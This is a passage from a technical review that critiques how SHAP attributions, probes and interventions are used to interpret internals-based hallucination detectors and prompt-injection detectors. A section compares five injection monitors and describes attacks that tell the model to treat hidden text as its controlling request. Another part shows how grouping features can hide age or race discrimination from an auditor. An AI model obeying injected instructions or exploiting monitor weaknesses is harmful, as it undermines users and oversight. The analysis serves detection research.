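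In one group of experiments, researchers sorted ages into ranges, retrained the classifier and compared each person's SHAP feature ranking with the original. On the income data, age moved by up to 20 places for some people. When it had originally ranked first, it often dropped three to five places. Age generally became more important as the number of ranges increased.

A shift of 20 places is possible with only eight features because the researchers used one-hot encoding, which turns a feature such as occupation into a separate yes-or-no column for every category, so the ranking has many more than eight entries. Hwang and colleagues point out that this can lead to odd explanations even for a single yes-or-no fact. If a medical classifier has separate columns for "smoker" and "non-smoker", the explanation might assign credit to both, or a lot to one and very little to the other. To measure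 the importance of race as a whole, they added up the weights of its columns.

These results do not show that SHAP's attributions were wrong. A classifier given only whether someone is above or below 50 has less information about age and may actually rely on it less. Retraining alone can also change how features rank, as experiments by Caraker and colleagues showed.

Another group of experiments avoids both problems. The researchers kept a classifier trained on exact ages and changed only the data they gave to SHAP. For one person in the income data, they replaced the exact age with the median of one of 12 age ranges, and age fell from first place to fifth. (The paper gives the original SHAP value as 0.99 in one place and −0.59 in another, so the size of the drop is unclear.)

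They then used a search procedure to find the ranges that pushed age as far down the ranking as possible, as a company might do to hide age discrimination from an auditor. This usually lowered age's rank more than ranges of equal width did. With just two ranges on the income data, however, only 88.6 percent of the explanations still added up to the classifier's original prediction. An auditor with access to the original predictions could notice the mismatch.

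The importance of race was easier to hide. On the insurance data, merging White and Black people into one category brought it close to zero, and 98 percent of the explanations still matched the original predictions. The merged feature can't distinguish White people from Black people, so its low score doesn't show whether the classifier treats them differently.

Detectors built on internals often use similar groupings. For example, a feature might be the share of tokens with a top probability below 0.5. This feature treats 0.49 and 0.01 as the same but separates 0.49 from 0.51. If the useful distinction is between 0.3 and 0.01, the feature will receive little attribution, and token probability will look less informative than it is.

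### A text feature at the top of an internals detector

In *HALLUSHIFT++* (December 2025), Nath, Basu and colleagues extended HalluShift to language models that describe images. The new detector splits each description into chunks, such as an object, an object with an adjective, or two objects and the relation between them. It then classifies each chunk as correct or as one of three kinds of hallucination. Of the 74 features it uses per chunk, 71 are computed from internals, and the other three are the chunk's length, its position in the description and the total number of chunks.

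With Llama-3.2-11B-Vision as the monitored model, the most important feature is the chunk's position, with a score of 0.2142, followed by the number of chunks, at 0.0309. Both can be computed from the text without the model's internals, although the paper presents hallucination as a matter of irregularities between the model's layers. The researchers also highlight the average uncertainty of the tokens, at 0.0175, and the share of distinct tokens, at 0.0134. The share of distinct tokens also comes from the text.

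Position may really be related to hallucination, since a model that has already described the main objects might start guessing. But the detector's design could also favor position. The formulas for the confidence features average over all the tokens in a description. If every chunk in a description receives the same averages, those features cannot distinguish true chunks from false ones within it, but position can. The labels could also favor position. The method checks chunks against existing annotations, so a real background object that the annotators left out would count as a hallucination, and descriptions probably mention such objects late.

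Much of HalluShift++'s improvement over the original HalluShift seems to come from the chunks. The gain was 17 to 38 percentage points of AUROC on image descriptions, but only about 1 to 3 points on text question answering. In a separate test, AUROC rose from 0.612 without chunks to 0.847 with all three types. That increase does not measure the chunks' value alone, because judging a whole description is a different task from judging one chunk.

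As with BEACON's chart, internal features may matter as a group even though each has a low bar. There are 71 of them, and an average score of 0.0031 would give them a total of 0.22, slightly more than position has. Whether that total would be meaningful depends on the type of importance score, which the paper doesn't identify. SHAP values can be combined within a group, but the losses from shuffling features one at a time cannot simply be added, because the model may still get the same information from copies of the shuffled feature.

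Some of the 74 features are equal to 1 minus another feature. One feature, c, measures how similar an early layer is to a late one, and another is 1 − c. Likewise, the repetition score is 1 minus the share of distinct tokens, which is also a feature. The second feature in each pair adds no information and only allows credit to be split between the two, although Nath and colleagues say the first pair gives the classifier two perspectives.

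### Does "disagreement in the middle layers" describe the formula?

The 15 features of the *Latent Debate* detector, also from December 2025, overlap heavily. They use five statistics to summarize leanings that run from −1 for "False" to 1 for "True". Chen and colleagues adjust each leaning to account for its neighbors, and four of the statistics are the average and variance of the leanings before and after this adjustment. The fifth counts how often connected leanings have opposite signs. The variance before adjustment ranks highest, and the researchers interpret it as disagreement.

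Averages and variances of the same numbers are not independent. For values between −1 and 1,

variance ≤ 1 − average²

If the average leaning is 0.9, the variance can't exceed 0.19, but if the average is 0, it can reach 1. High variance is possible only when the average is not extreme, so it may partly indicate that the monitored model lacks a confident overall leaning. In the paper's November 2026 revision, the two statistics perform similarly as detectors on their own. Over six datasets, variance has a mean AUROC of 0.61 and the average leaning has 0.59, with a difference of at most 0.05 on each dataset. The two statistics may still contain different information, but their similar AUROCs make it hard to argue from the SHAP chart that disagreement matters more than confidence.

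Variance is also an imperfect measure of disagreement. Leanings of 0.1 and 0.9 both favor "True" but have a variance of 0.16, while leanings of −0.1 and 0.1 favor opposite answers but have a variance of only 0.01. The formula also ignores order, so a steady move from "False" to "True" over several layers can have the same variance as constant switching between them.

The count of opposite signs is closer to the ordinary meaning of disagreement, but by itself it is no better than chance, with a mean AUROC of 0.49. It could still be useful in combination with other features or within one region. For now, though, the claim that internal disagreement accompanies hallucination depends on variance, the less direct measure, and on TruthfulQA hallucinations tended to have lower variance than correct answers (AUROC 0.39).

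The meaning of "middle layers" also depends on how the layers are grouped. Chen and colleagues divided them into three equal regions and report no other divisions. In a monitored model with 32 layers, each region covers 10 or 11. A signal confined to layers 8 through 14 would be split between the lower and middle regions and might not stand out in either. A signal in layer 20 alone would appear to belong to the entire middle third.

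The paper notes that low importance does not prove that a layer is dispensable, and it tests whether the lower layers are necessary by removing the first 12. This raised AUROC by 0.1 to 2.6 percentage points on three datasets and lowered it by 2.1 points on TruthfulQA, which suggests that the detector can mostly do without them. The test doesn't show where in the remaining layers the signal is. A SHAP chart with four or six regions would have tested that more directly.

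A study of image-describing models had data that could test a similar claim, and the results do not fit it well. *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) uses two features per layer, one based on attention to parts of the image and the other on the similarity between words and parts of the image. Its SHAP chart gives the most credit to middle layers, and the paper reports that layers 12 to 24 or so also performed best when the researchers retrained the detector on a few layers at a time. But its own table shows otherwise:

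| Layers used | AUROC, attention feature | AUROC, similarity feature |
|---|---|---|
| 6–12 | 0.724 | 0.765 |
| 13–18 | 0.692 | 0.733 |
| 19–24 | 0.683 | 0.688 |
| 25–33 | 0.646 | 0.754 |
| All | 0.858 | 0.844 |

Layers 6 to 12 did best for both features, and for the similarity feature the last layers came second. The SHAP chart could still accurately describe the full detector, which may rely on middle layers even though others contain more information on their own. But the chart and the retraining results don't confirm each other. The full detector also did much better than any of the four groups, so the signal is probably spread over many layers, or partly in the earliest ones, which none of the groups included.

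### Five ways to detect a prompt injection

Features with similar purposes can track different things. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material a language model has to process, such as an email or a web page. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five methods that look for signs of such attacks in a model's internals:

- PIShield applies a linear probe to the hidden state of the prompt's last token. Its training labels show whether a prompt contains an injection.
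- J-Lens translates hidden states into words and looks for ones such as "injection" and "fraud". A logistic regression combines the results.
- Attention Tracker measures how much certain heads attend to the outside material instead of the user's task.
- Role Confusion uses a probe to measure how much the outside material resembles a system message internally.
- An exposure probe from Jianshuo Dong and colleagues reads the hidden state just before the response begins. Its labels show whether the latest result from a tool contained an injection.

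The researchers adapted all five methods to the same prompt format and tested them on two monitored models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Each test used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts. An attack counted as successful if a language model judged that the response had followed the attacker's instruction. By this measure, 800 attacks succeeded against Qwen and 569 against Gemma. The table shows the AUROC of each method for separating successful and failed attacks from the harmless prompts.

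| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and J-Lens were better at detecting failed attacks, and the other three were better at detecting successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection is easy for the monitored model to recognize and reject, so signs of recognition are strongest when the attack fails. Attention Tracker may instead pick up how much the outside material influences the response.

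PIShield and Attention Tracker have nearly equal AUROCs across all 2,000 attacks on Qwen, 0.793 and 0.794. This tie depends on the share of attacks that succeeded. The researchers had added stronger versions of failed attacks until 40 percent succeeded. If only 20 percent had succeeded, and the AUROCs for successful and failed attacks had stayed the same, PIShield would have led by 0.85 to 0.74. At 80 percent, Attention Tracker would have led by 0.90 to 0.69. A detector trained on both measures could likewise give more weight to either one, depending on which attacks its developers collected.

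The explanation based on recognition and influence is plausible but incomplete. Dong's probe and PIShield are both linear probes that read a hidden state near the end of the prompt, and both use labels for whether an injection is present, yet they fall on opposite sides. They differ in their training data and in the layers they read, and either difference could be the cause.

Wording could also explain some of the gap. The strengthened attacks add an instruction to treat the hidden text as the controlling request, and they make up 41 percent of the successful attacks on Gemma. But they make up only 7 percent of those on Qwen, where Attention Tracker shows an equally large gap. The researchers acknowledge that differences in wording, length and type of attack could affect the scores, and they call for interventions to test the relationship.

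Attention Tracker's formula leaves room for another misunderstanding. For each selected head, the score is essentially

attention to outside material / (attention to task + attention to outside material)

If 2 percent of a head's attention goes to the outside material, 2 percent to the task, and 96 percent to the start-of-text marker, the score is 0.5, the same as if all its attention were split evenly between the outside material and the task. A high score therefore shows only that the outside material received more attention than the task did, which may still be very little.

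### What a feature's name adds

A SHAP chart shows each feature's name but not its formula, and the name often includes an interpretation. For example, "parametric knowledge" suggests facts stored in the monitored model's weights. If the feature with that name measures how much the feed-forward updates change the next-token probabilities, it could also be high when those updates fix the grammar or continue a repeated phrase. A long bar would show that the detector relies on the size of the change. Showing that hallucinations come from stored knowledge overriding the supplied text would require separate evidence.

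Even a familiar feature name can mislead. HalluShift++ has a feature called mean perplexity that averages 1/p over the tokens, where p is the top token's probability. Perplexity is normally the geometric mean of 1/p, where p is the probability of the token in the text, and the two can rank answers differently. If an answer has four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05, the usual formula gives 2.3 and the HalluShift++ version gives 5.8. If all four probabilities are 0.4, both give 2.5. The second answer therefore scores as more uncertain under the usual formula, but the first scores as far more uncertain under the HalluShift++ version because of a single token.

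Nath and colleagues' "attention concentration" feature measures how unequal the attention weights are in the last three layers. They interpret high values as a focus on relevant parts of the image. But the formula uses all of a layer's attention weights, regardless of where the attention goes, so a head that puts almost all its attention on a punctuation mark would also score high.

Researchers still have a reason to use hand-crafted features instead of raw hidden states, because some evidence suggests that the features generalize better. Chen and colleagues trained detectors of both kinds on common-sense claims and tested them on five other datasets. Their feature-based detector had an average AUROC of 0.753, compared with 0.689 for a probe on raw hidden states. However, both were close to chance on TruthfulQA, and the probe used only the last layer, so a probe on a middle layer might have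 done better.

The more important advantage is that other people can find flaws in a formula. Anyone can work out that variance has a ceiling set by the average, or that 1 − c repeats c. The 4,096 dimensions of a hidden state have no comparable formulas to check. In HalluShift++, position was a named feature, so the chart showed its importance. A probe on a hidden state might also detect hallucinations partly by how far into a description they occur, but its coefficients would not show this.

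## Does a feature's importance show how the monitored model works?

Suppose a feature measures how widely one attention head spreads its attention. It tops the SHAP chart every time researchers retrain the detector, it differs between hallucinated and correct answers on new data, and its name matches its formula. This evidence does not establish that the head makes the monitored model hallucinate, because a recording of the head cannot show what would have happened if the head had behaved differently.

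The head's behavior may be a symptom of an earlier fault. Suppose an early layer fails to identify a person's name. A head in the middle layers then has nothing relevant to attend to, so its attention spreads out, and a later feed-forward layer supplies a common but wrong birth date. The detector can use the head's behavior to predict the error, but narrowing the head's attention would not correct the date.

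The head may also be responding to the text. If a document mentions four different dates, the head's attention may spread over all of them, and the monitored model may also make more errors on such documents. In that case, the feature identifies confusing documents, which someone could do without looking inside the model.

Finally, the monitored model may never use what the head writes. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, u and c. Both are 1 when the monitored model is about to answer "yes" and −1 when it is about to answer "no", but the model's final matrix uses only u. A detector that computes (u + c)/2 predicts every answer correctly, and u and c have equal SHAP values. Changing u from 1 to −1 would change the model's answer, but changing c would not.

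### Decodable information and used information

Researchers who train probes on hidden states have dealt with this problem for years. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, started from a more basic doubt, that a probe might succeed because it had learned the task by itself. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could get them right only by memorizing which word had which tag.

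| Probe | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Both probes did equally well on the real task, but the neural network could memorize almost any labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on random labels. A linear probe was more selective on ELMo's second layer than on its first (31.4 against 26.0), even though it was slightly more accurate on the first (97.2 against 96.6 percent).

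A selective probe shows that the information is in the hidden states, but not that the language model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, says early work largely took this use for granted. He describes experiments in which a property never varied in a model's training data, so the model had no reason to learn it, yet probes could sometimes read it from the model's internals. If every training sentence is in the past tense, for example, tense cannot help with the task. He also cites a study in which models were more likely to act on a property when probes could extract it easily. Decodability is therefore weak evidence of use.

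A stronger test is to remove the information. According to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), Elazar and colleagues used a linear probe to find the directions in the hidden state that carried a property, deleted those directions and measured how much the language model's performance changed. Probing first and then intervening is now standard advice. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, recommends using probes to shortlist layers and heads, then intervening on them to find out what they do.

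Recent studies still find large gaps between what a probe can read from a model's internals and what the model uses. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), a probe on OLMo-2-1B accurately read the quantity needed to predict a sequence optimally, yet the model predicted poorly. Replacing the model's entire hidden state also did not have the expected effect on its output. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a similar gap in transformers that process nested brackets.

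Conversely, the monitored model may use a component that has a low importance score. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count objects in images. Swapping the objects' middle-layer states between images changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from those states. In the final layer, probes could recover the count, but swapping the states did not affect the answer.

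### Retrieved text against stored knowledge

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. The model sometimes contradicts those documents. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this happens when feed-forward layers, which the paper treats as the store of facts learned in training, override the retrieved text. Its detector uses two scores, meant to measure how much the model draws on the retrieved text and how much it draws on those stored facts.

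Each attention head has an external context score. For each token of the response, the method finds the 10 percent of document tokens that the head attends to most and averages their final-layer hidden states into a vector e. It then compares e with x, the final-layer hidden state of the response token:

external context score = cos(e, x)

Each feed-forward layer has a parametric knowledge score. The method applies the final output matrix to the hidden state just before and just after the layer's update, which gives two rough next-token distributions, and measures how different they are:

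parametric knowledge score = JSD(q_before, q_after)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and larger the more they differ. The method averages each score over the response. The detector then sums the parametric scores of selected layers and the context scores of selected heads, multiplies each sum by a weight, and subtracts the context result from the parametric one.

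With Llama-2-7B as the monitored model, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones. The difference was usually larger (correlation 0.41) for copying heads, whose weights tend to make the tokens they attend to more likely in the output. Late feed-forward layers had higher parametric scores in hallucinated responses.

The heads may agree so closely because of how the scores are computed. All 1,024 scores for a token use the same x, and a head affects only which document tokens go into e. If a response drifts from the document's subject, x will probably be less similar to most document tokens, so nearly every head's score will fall, whichever document tokens the head selects. Recomputing the scores with randomly chosen document tokens would show how much of the difference depends on attention.

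A follow-up test by Sun and colleagues is also evidence against the heads being the cause. They used GPT-4o to check whether the passage with the most attention in hallucinated responses was the relevant one, and it was in 77.5 percent of cases. They conclude that Llama usually attends to the right information but loses it later. If so, a low context score for a copying head usually reflects a fault elsewhere.

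The parametric score also has a problem, because it may not measure how much stored knowledge the feed-forward layers supply. Sun and colleagues compared hallucinated responses with truthful responses to questions that Llama could answer correctly without the document. The scores were lower for the questions it could answer, which they count as support because it again links high scores to hallucination. But if the score measured the supply of stored knowledge, it might well be higher for questions whose answers Llama has stored. The formula measures how much a layer changes the prediction, and a simpler explanation is that the prediction settles early when the answer is easy, which leaves later layers with little to change.

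Unlike most detector studies, *ReDeEP* includes interventions. In one, the researchers replaced the attention scores of the top 32 copying heads with random numbers. In another, they multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. They did the same to nearby heads and layers for comparison, then measured how much worse Llama became at predicting the tokens of truthful responses. Disrupting the selected components worsened its predictions significantly more, and the researchers conclude that these components have a causal relationship with hallucination.

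The experiment shows that the components matter for producing truthful text, but it doesn't show that they cause hallucinations. Suppose the intervention cuts the probability of a truthful answer from 0.6 to 0.2 and that of a hallucinated answer from 0.3 to 0.05. The measured loss rises sharply, but the truthful answer goes from twice as likely as the hallucinated one to four times as likely. Multiplying a layer's output by ten could also disrupt grammar and anything else the layer contributes to. Measuring the loss on hallucinated responses as well would have helped to distinguish a shift toward hallucination from general disruption.

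A second experiment comes closer to testing the claim. When the detector's score for a token passed a threshold, the method strengthened the copying heads and weakened the selected feed-forward layers. On one dataset, it multiplied the heads' output by 5 and the layers' output by 0.2 for the two Llama-2 models. GPT-4o compared the resulting answers with those of the unmodified models and judged them more truthful overall. This is evidence that the components can influence how faithful an answer is. However, making a language model copy more from a correct document could fix errors whatever their cause. The method also changed heads and layers together, so the comparison can't show which change helped. Applying the same multipliers to other heads and layers would show whether the improvement depends on the selected ones.

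The detector's settings also fit poorly with the idea of a specific set of knowledge layers. The token-level detector on Llama-3-8B used 30 of the 32 feed-forward layers on one dataset and only one on the other. On the first dataset, parametric scores alone had an AUROC of 0.610, context scores alone had 0.734, and the two together had 0.752, so the layers that supposedly override the document added little to the context scores.

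### When one language model reads another's answer

*InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same scores to Qwen3-0.6b, a much smaller language model, using questions about companies' financial reports. Qwen3-0.6b has 28 layers with 16 heads each, which gives 448 context scores, one per head, and 28 parametric scores, one per layer. The detector used 341 of these 476 features after pruning.

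As in the earlier study, Tan and colleagues found higher context scores in truthful responses for every head, and higher parametric scores in hallucinated responses for late feed-forward layers. But they did not find the link with copying heads. They measured copying with a different formula that takes less computation, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. Still, the link is one of the main reasons for interpreting a low context score as a failure to copy, and it may not hold outside the Llama models.

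The researchers then used the detector on responses written by GPT-4.1-mini. Qwen3-0.6b read each document and response, and the detector used the numbers recorded inside Qwen. It did about as well as on Qwen's own responses:

| Who wrote the response | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6b | 63.9% | 89.8% | 74.68% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 62.9% | 94.0% | 75.36% |

This is useful for detection, because companies rarely give outsiders access to the internals of their language models. But nothing inside Qwen could have caused the errors, because GPT-4.1-mini had finished writing the text before Qwen processed it. Even if a SHAP chart for these alarms gave a long bar to a feed-forward layer in Qwen, it would show nothing about how GPT-4.1-mini made its mistake.

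The result also weakens the causal interpretation for Qwen's own responses. The recorded numbers for those responses come from the model that made the error, so they could reflect its cause. But if the detector works equally well on responses Qwen didn't write, a simpler explanation is that it mainly detects a mismatch between the response and the document in both cases. The similar F1 scores don't prove this, since the detector could rely on different features in the two settings. Comparing its SHAP values for the two sets of responses would help show whether it does.

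Most of the features do not measure Qwen's internal representation of the text. The context score in *InterpDetect* compares whole passages using a separate text encoder called BGE. For each sentence of the response, a head in Qwen selects the passage it attends to most, and BGE measures how similar that passage is to the sentence. One version of *ReDeEP* works the same way. Two heads that select the same passage for a sentence therefore get the same score. In a sample entry that Tan and colleagues print, the prompt has five passages, so the 448 context scores for a sentence can take at most five different values.

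When the researchers asked Qwen3-0.6b directly whether GPT-4.1-mini's responses were supported, its F1 was only 44.83 percent. They attribute the detector's much better result to its use of Qwen's internal signals, but BGE may account for some of the improvement. Comparing the detector with one that picks the most similar passage using BGE alone would show how much Qwen's attention contributes, but the study does not include this comparison.

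Tan and colleagues run one language model's answers through another. They justify this by assuming that a response grounded in a document should rely more on the document than on stored knowledge, and that this expectation is "model-agnostic". The assumption is reasonable as a statement about the text, because a faithful answer agrees with its source whichever model wrote it, and a second model can often detect whether it does.

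This conclusion about mechanisms does not follow. Suppose GPT-4.1-mini gives a company's revenue from its training data instead of the figure in the document. Qwen may never have learned that revenue figure, in which case its feed-forward layers can't show that stored knowledge overrode the document. GPT-4.1-mini might also copy an unusual figure correctly from the document, while Qwen's late layers change their predictions a great deal as it reads that figure. The parametric score would then be high even though GPT-4.1-mini relied entirely on the document.

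The paper's abstract nevertheless says that hallucinations "arise when later-layer FFN modules disproportionately inject parametric knowledge into the residual stream" (FFN modules are feed-forward layers, and the residual stream is the running hidden state). The study's evidence for this is a correlation. Its limitations section says that intervening during generation would require access to the layers of the model generating the text, which the proxy method lacks.

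### Two maps of important heads

Other researchers use SHAP to map which attention heads matter across an entire language model. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) studied StarCoder2, a family of models that write code. They hid small parts of Java programs, such as a variable name or the end of a line, and had StarCoder2 fill them in.

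An image-processing network compressed each head's attention weights as a picture, and a clustering program sorted the compressed pictures into types for each head. Each head's type became one feature, giving 720 features for the smallest model and 1,920 for the largest. CatBoost, a boosted-tree library that handles categories well, used these features to predict whether the completion was correct. Its accuracy ranged from about 55 to 70 percent, on data where half the completions were correct.

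Katzy and colleagues calculated each head's average SHAP value for each type of pattern and mapped the largest gap between types. Only a few heads stood out, and which ones varied by task. The maps became sparser as the models grew, and the researchers suggest that heads become more specialized in larger models.

The map could look sparse for other reasons. Boosted trees can concentrate credit on one of several interchangeable heads. If the number of splits stays similar while the number of heads rises from 720 to 1,920, a larger share of heads will get little or no credit. The largest gap also tends to grow with the number of pattern types, since rare types have noisy averages. A head that always shows the same pattern gets a SHAP value of zero because its feature never changes, so the map would leave it blank even if StarCoder2 could not work without it.

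Katzy and colleagues tested the map by setting the output of selected heads to zero. Accuracy collapsed when they removed many heads with extreme SHAP values, but declined gradually when they removed random heads or heads with values near zero. The size of the SHAP values therefore helped identify heads with an unusual effect on StarCoder2.

The sign was much less informative. Removing a few heads with the most positive values improved accuracy, even though positive values indicated patterns associated with correct completions. Removing a few with the most negative values also improved it. The researchers suggest that removal resolves a competition between circuits (groups of components that can each produce an answer), but say this needs more research. They also say that their method finds patterns and does not reveal detailed mechanisms.

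The largest improvement was on the end-of-line task, with 271 more correct completions out of 2,000. The correct answer in that task is a line ending, so a change that only made StarCoder2 more likely to end lines would look like an improvement. Counting how often it then ended lines in the wrong place would test whether this happened.

The test also used equal numbers of originally correct and incorrect completions. Suppose the intervention fixed 371 of the 1,000 incorrect ones and spoiled 100 of the 1,000 correct ones, for a net gain of 271. If StarCoder2 were normally right 80 percent of the time, the intervention would, at the same rates, fix 74 errors and introduce 80 in every 1,000 completions. Showing that removing these heads improves StarCoder2 would require testing on the ordinary mix of code.

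The second map comes from *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, which predicts whether answers to questions are correct. Its feature for each head is

1 − Σ a²

averaged over tokens, where a stands for the attention weights. Like entropy, it rises from zero as attention spreads, but it stays below 1. The paper's theory is that training sharpens attention when a language model learns something, so widely spread attention suggests that an answer does not rest on well-learned associations.

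The researchers use SHAP values for a logistic regression on these features to conclude that the middle layers carry the most signal. They summarize the values by the average depth of the layers with above-average importance, which ranges from 0.33 to 0.57 on a scale where 0 is the first layer and 1 is the last. But important layers scattered evenly through the network would also average about 0.5, as would two equal clusters at opposite ends. A chart of each layer's importance would be more convincing.

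The paper also cites a layer ablation, which varied the layers that supplied the detector's features while the language model ran unchanged. The researchers retrained the detector on features from the last layer, then added features from earlier layers, five layers at a time. AUROC rose at first and leveled off well before they had included all the layers. This shows how many layers the detector needs, counting back from the last, but it doesn't separate the contribution of the middle layers from that of the late ones.

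Another result suggests that the map partly describes the datasets. Averaging the feature over all heads, with no training, gave an AUROC of 0.736 across five language models and five datasets. A trained detector, which can weight some heads more than others, reached 0.867 on its training dataset but only about 0.74 on others. The learned weights therefore helped little on new kinds of questions. If the highlighted heads were a general source of errors, more of that advantage would probably carry over, although the models might also fail on different kinds of questions for different reasons.

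The researchers tested their theory on five versions of OLMo-2-1B saved during its training. When the correct answer to a question became much more likely between versions, attention sharpened more on that question than on others. The difference was tiny, at 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1, but statistically clear. This supports a link between learning and sharper attention, but it does not show that spread-out attention makes an answer wrong, since learning could change attention and answers separately.

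The text itself may explain some of the signal. The untrained average scored between 0.80 and 0.82 on three Qwen3 models and 0.733 on Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.536 on Llama-3.1-8B, the only model that did not write out its reasoning before answering. Hard questions may lead to longer reasoning, and this feature, like raw entropy, tends to rise with length. For example, evenly spread attention has a value of 0.90 over 10 tokens and 0.99 over 100. The researchers leave the difference between models as an open question. An easy first check would be to compare their detector with one that uses only the length of the reasoning.

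If the signal remained after that check, the next step would be to sharpen attention in the highlighted heads while the language model is answering. If the model then answered more questions correctly, that would be evidence that these heads contribute to errors, unless sharpening the same number of other heads in the same layers helped as much.

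## What happens when such an explanation is tested by changing the model's activations?

Researchers have three main ways to change a monitored model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. Patching replaces an activation with one from a different input. Steering strengthens or weakens an activation pattern while the model generates text, for example by adding a vector to the hidden state. The rest of the model then runs as usual, and researchers check whether its output changes.

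*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a patching test in which a language model completes the sentence "The city of Paris is located in the country of". If researchers replace part of the hidden state with the same part from a prompt about Tokyo, and the model answers "Japan", that part must carry information the model uses to name the country.

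If an intervention changes the output, the component can influence the output under those conditions. As with *ReDeEP*, this doesn't show that the component caused the original error, so researchers also need to change random components by the same amount and check whether the intervention harms the model's performance in general.

If changing a component's activations leaves the output the same, the output did not depend on that component alone. Other components may carry the same information or compensate for the loss. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from GPT-2, in which some attention heads stay mostly inactive until researchers ablate the heads that normally supply the answer.

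### A feature for cryptographic keys

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe an explanation that failed such a test. They studied GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". They generated 300 such prompts with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 got 239 right and 61 wrong.

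To look for signs of failure inside GPT-2, they used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that re-expresses a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, called features, of which nearly all are zero for any given token. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give the standard form:

features: a = σ(W₁x + b₁)

reconstruction: x̂ = W₂a + b₂

Here x is the hidden state, and σ sets low values to zero. Each feature's direction is a column of W₂, and the reconstruction adds up the directions of the active features. Training rewards accurate reconstructions that use few features. Researchers hope that each feature will respond to one recognizable thing, whereas a single number in a hidden state often responds to several. Unlike hand-crafted features, these have no formula that researchers chose. Another language model usually suggests a label for each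 feature based on the text that activates it.

The autoencoder turned the 768 numbers of GPT-2's hidden state at layer 8 into 24,576 features. Moghadasi and Ghaderi averaged each feature over the last three tokens of the prompt. A logistic regression on the 100 features that differed most between failed and successful runs predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.927.

Feature 17,491, labeled "cryptographic keys", had the largest difference, averaging 10.28 on failed prompts and 0.18 on successful ones. One of the eight objects in the prompts was "the keys", and GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts that mentioned them, compared with 19 of the other 255. This suggested that the word "keys" activates a feature for the wrong kind of key, which then interferes with working out who receives them. The researchers wrote down this explanation and tested it with three controls.

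The first test was an ablation that subtracted the feature's contribution from the hidden state at every token of the 45 prompts. If the feature had caused the failures, accuracy should have risen, but the number of correct answers fell from three to two. Accuracy on the other 255 prompts did not change.

For the second control, they trained the same kind of classifier on the raw hidden state. Its AUROC was 0.929, so using sparse features gave the detector named inputs but did not make it more accurate. This result is weak evidence about what caused the failures, since the features are computed from the hidden state and cannot add information to it. But it means the detector's accuracy is no evidence that these particular features are special.

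The third control repeated the analysis on prompts generated with five random seeds, including the original one. GPT-2 failed on 75 to 93 percent of the "keys" prompts, depending on the seed, but feature 17,491 ranked first only in the original run. Three other features ranked first in the remaining four runs. In the original run, those three ranked second, third and fifth, with effect sizes of 2.90, 2.89 and 2.78, compared with 2.93 for feature 17,491, so a small change in the data was enough to alter the order.

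Moghadasi and Ghaderi kept the finding about the word "keys" but withdrew their interpretation of the feature. They offered three explanations for the failed ablation, without choosing between them. The feature may only register that the word is present, several features may share the effect, or the intervention may need to target an earlier layer.

The results are consistent with feature 17,491 responding to the word "keys". The feature was active on 42 failed prompts and 3 successful ones, the same split as among the prompts containing "keys". A detector that only checked for that word would have an AUROC of 0.838, compared with 0.839 for the feature alone. The other leading features are active on failed and successful prompts in similar ratios, so they probably respond to the same word.

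The failures may also have a simpler cause. People often write "the keys to the car", so GPT-2 may have continued with "the" instead of a name, and the scoring counted anything but the right name as a failure. Reading the 42 failed completions would show whether GPT-2 ever confused John with Mary. Choosing the object at random makes the comparison between objects an experiment, so the effect of the word itself is well established without looking inside the model.

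### Neurons that predict hallucinations

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons associated with hallucination. A neuron here is one of the numbers in the middle of a feed-forward update, between its two matrix multiplications. For each neuron, they measured

contribution = size of the neuron's own output / size of the layer's total output

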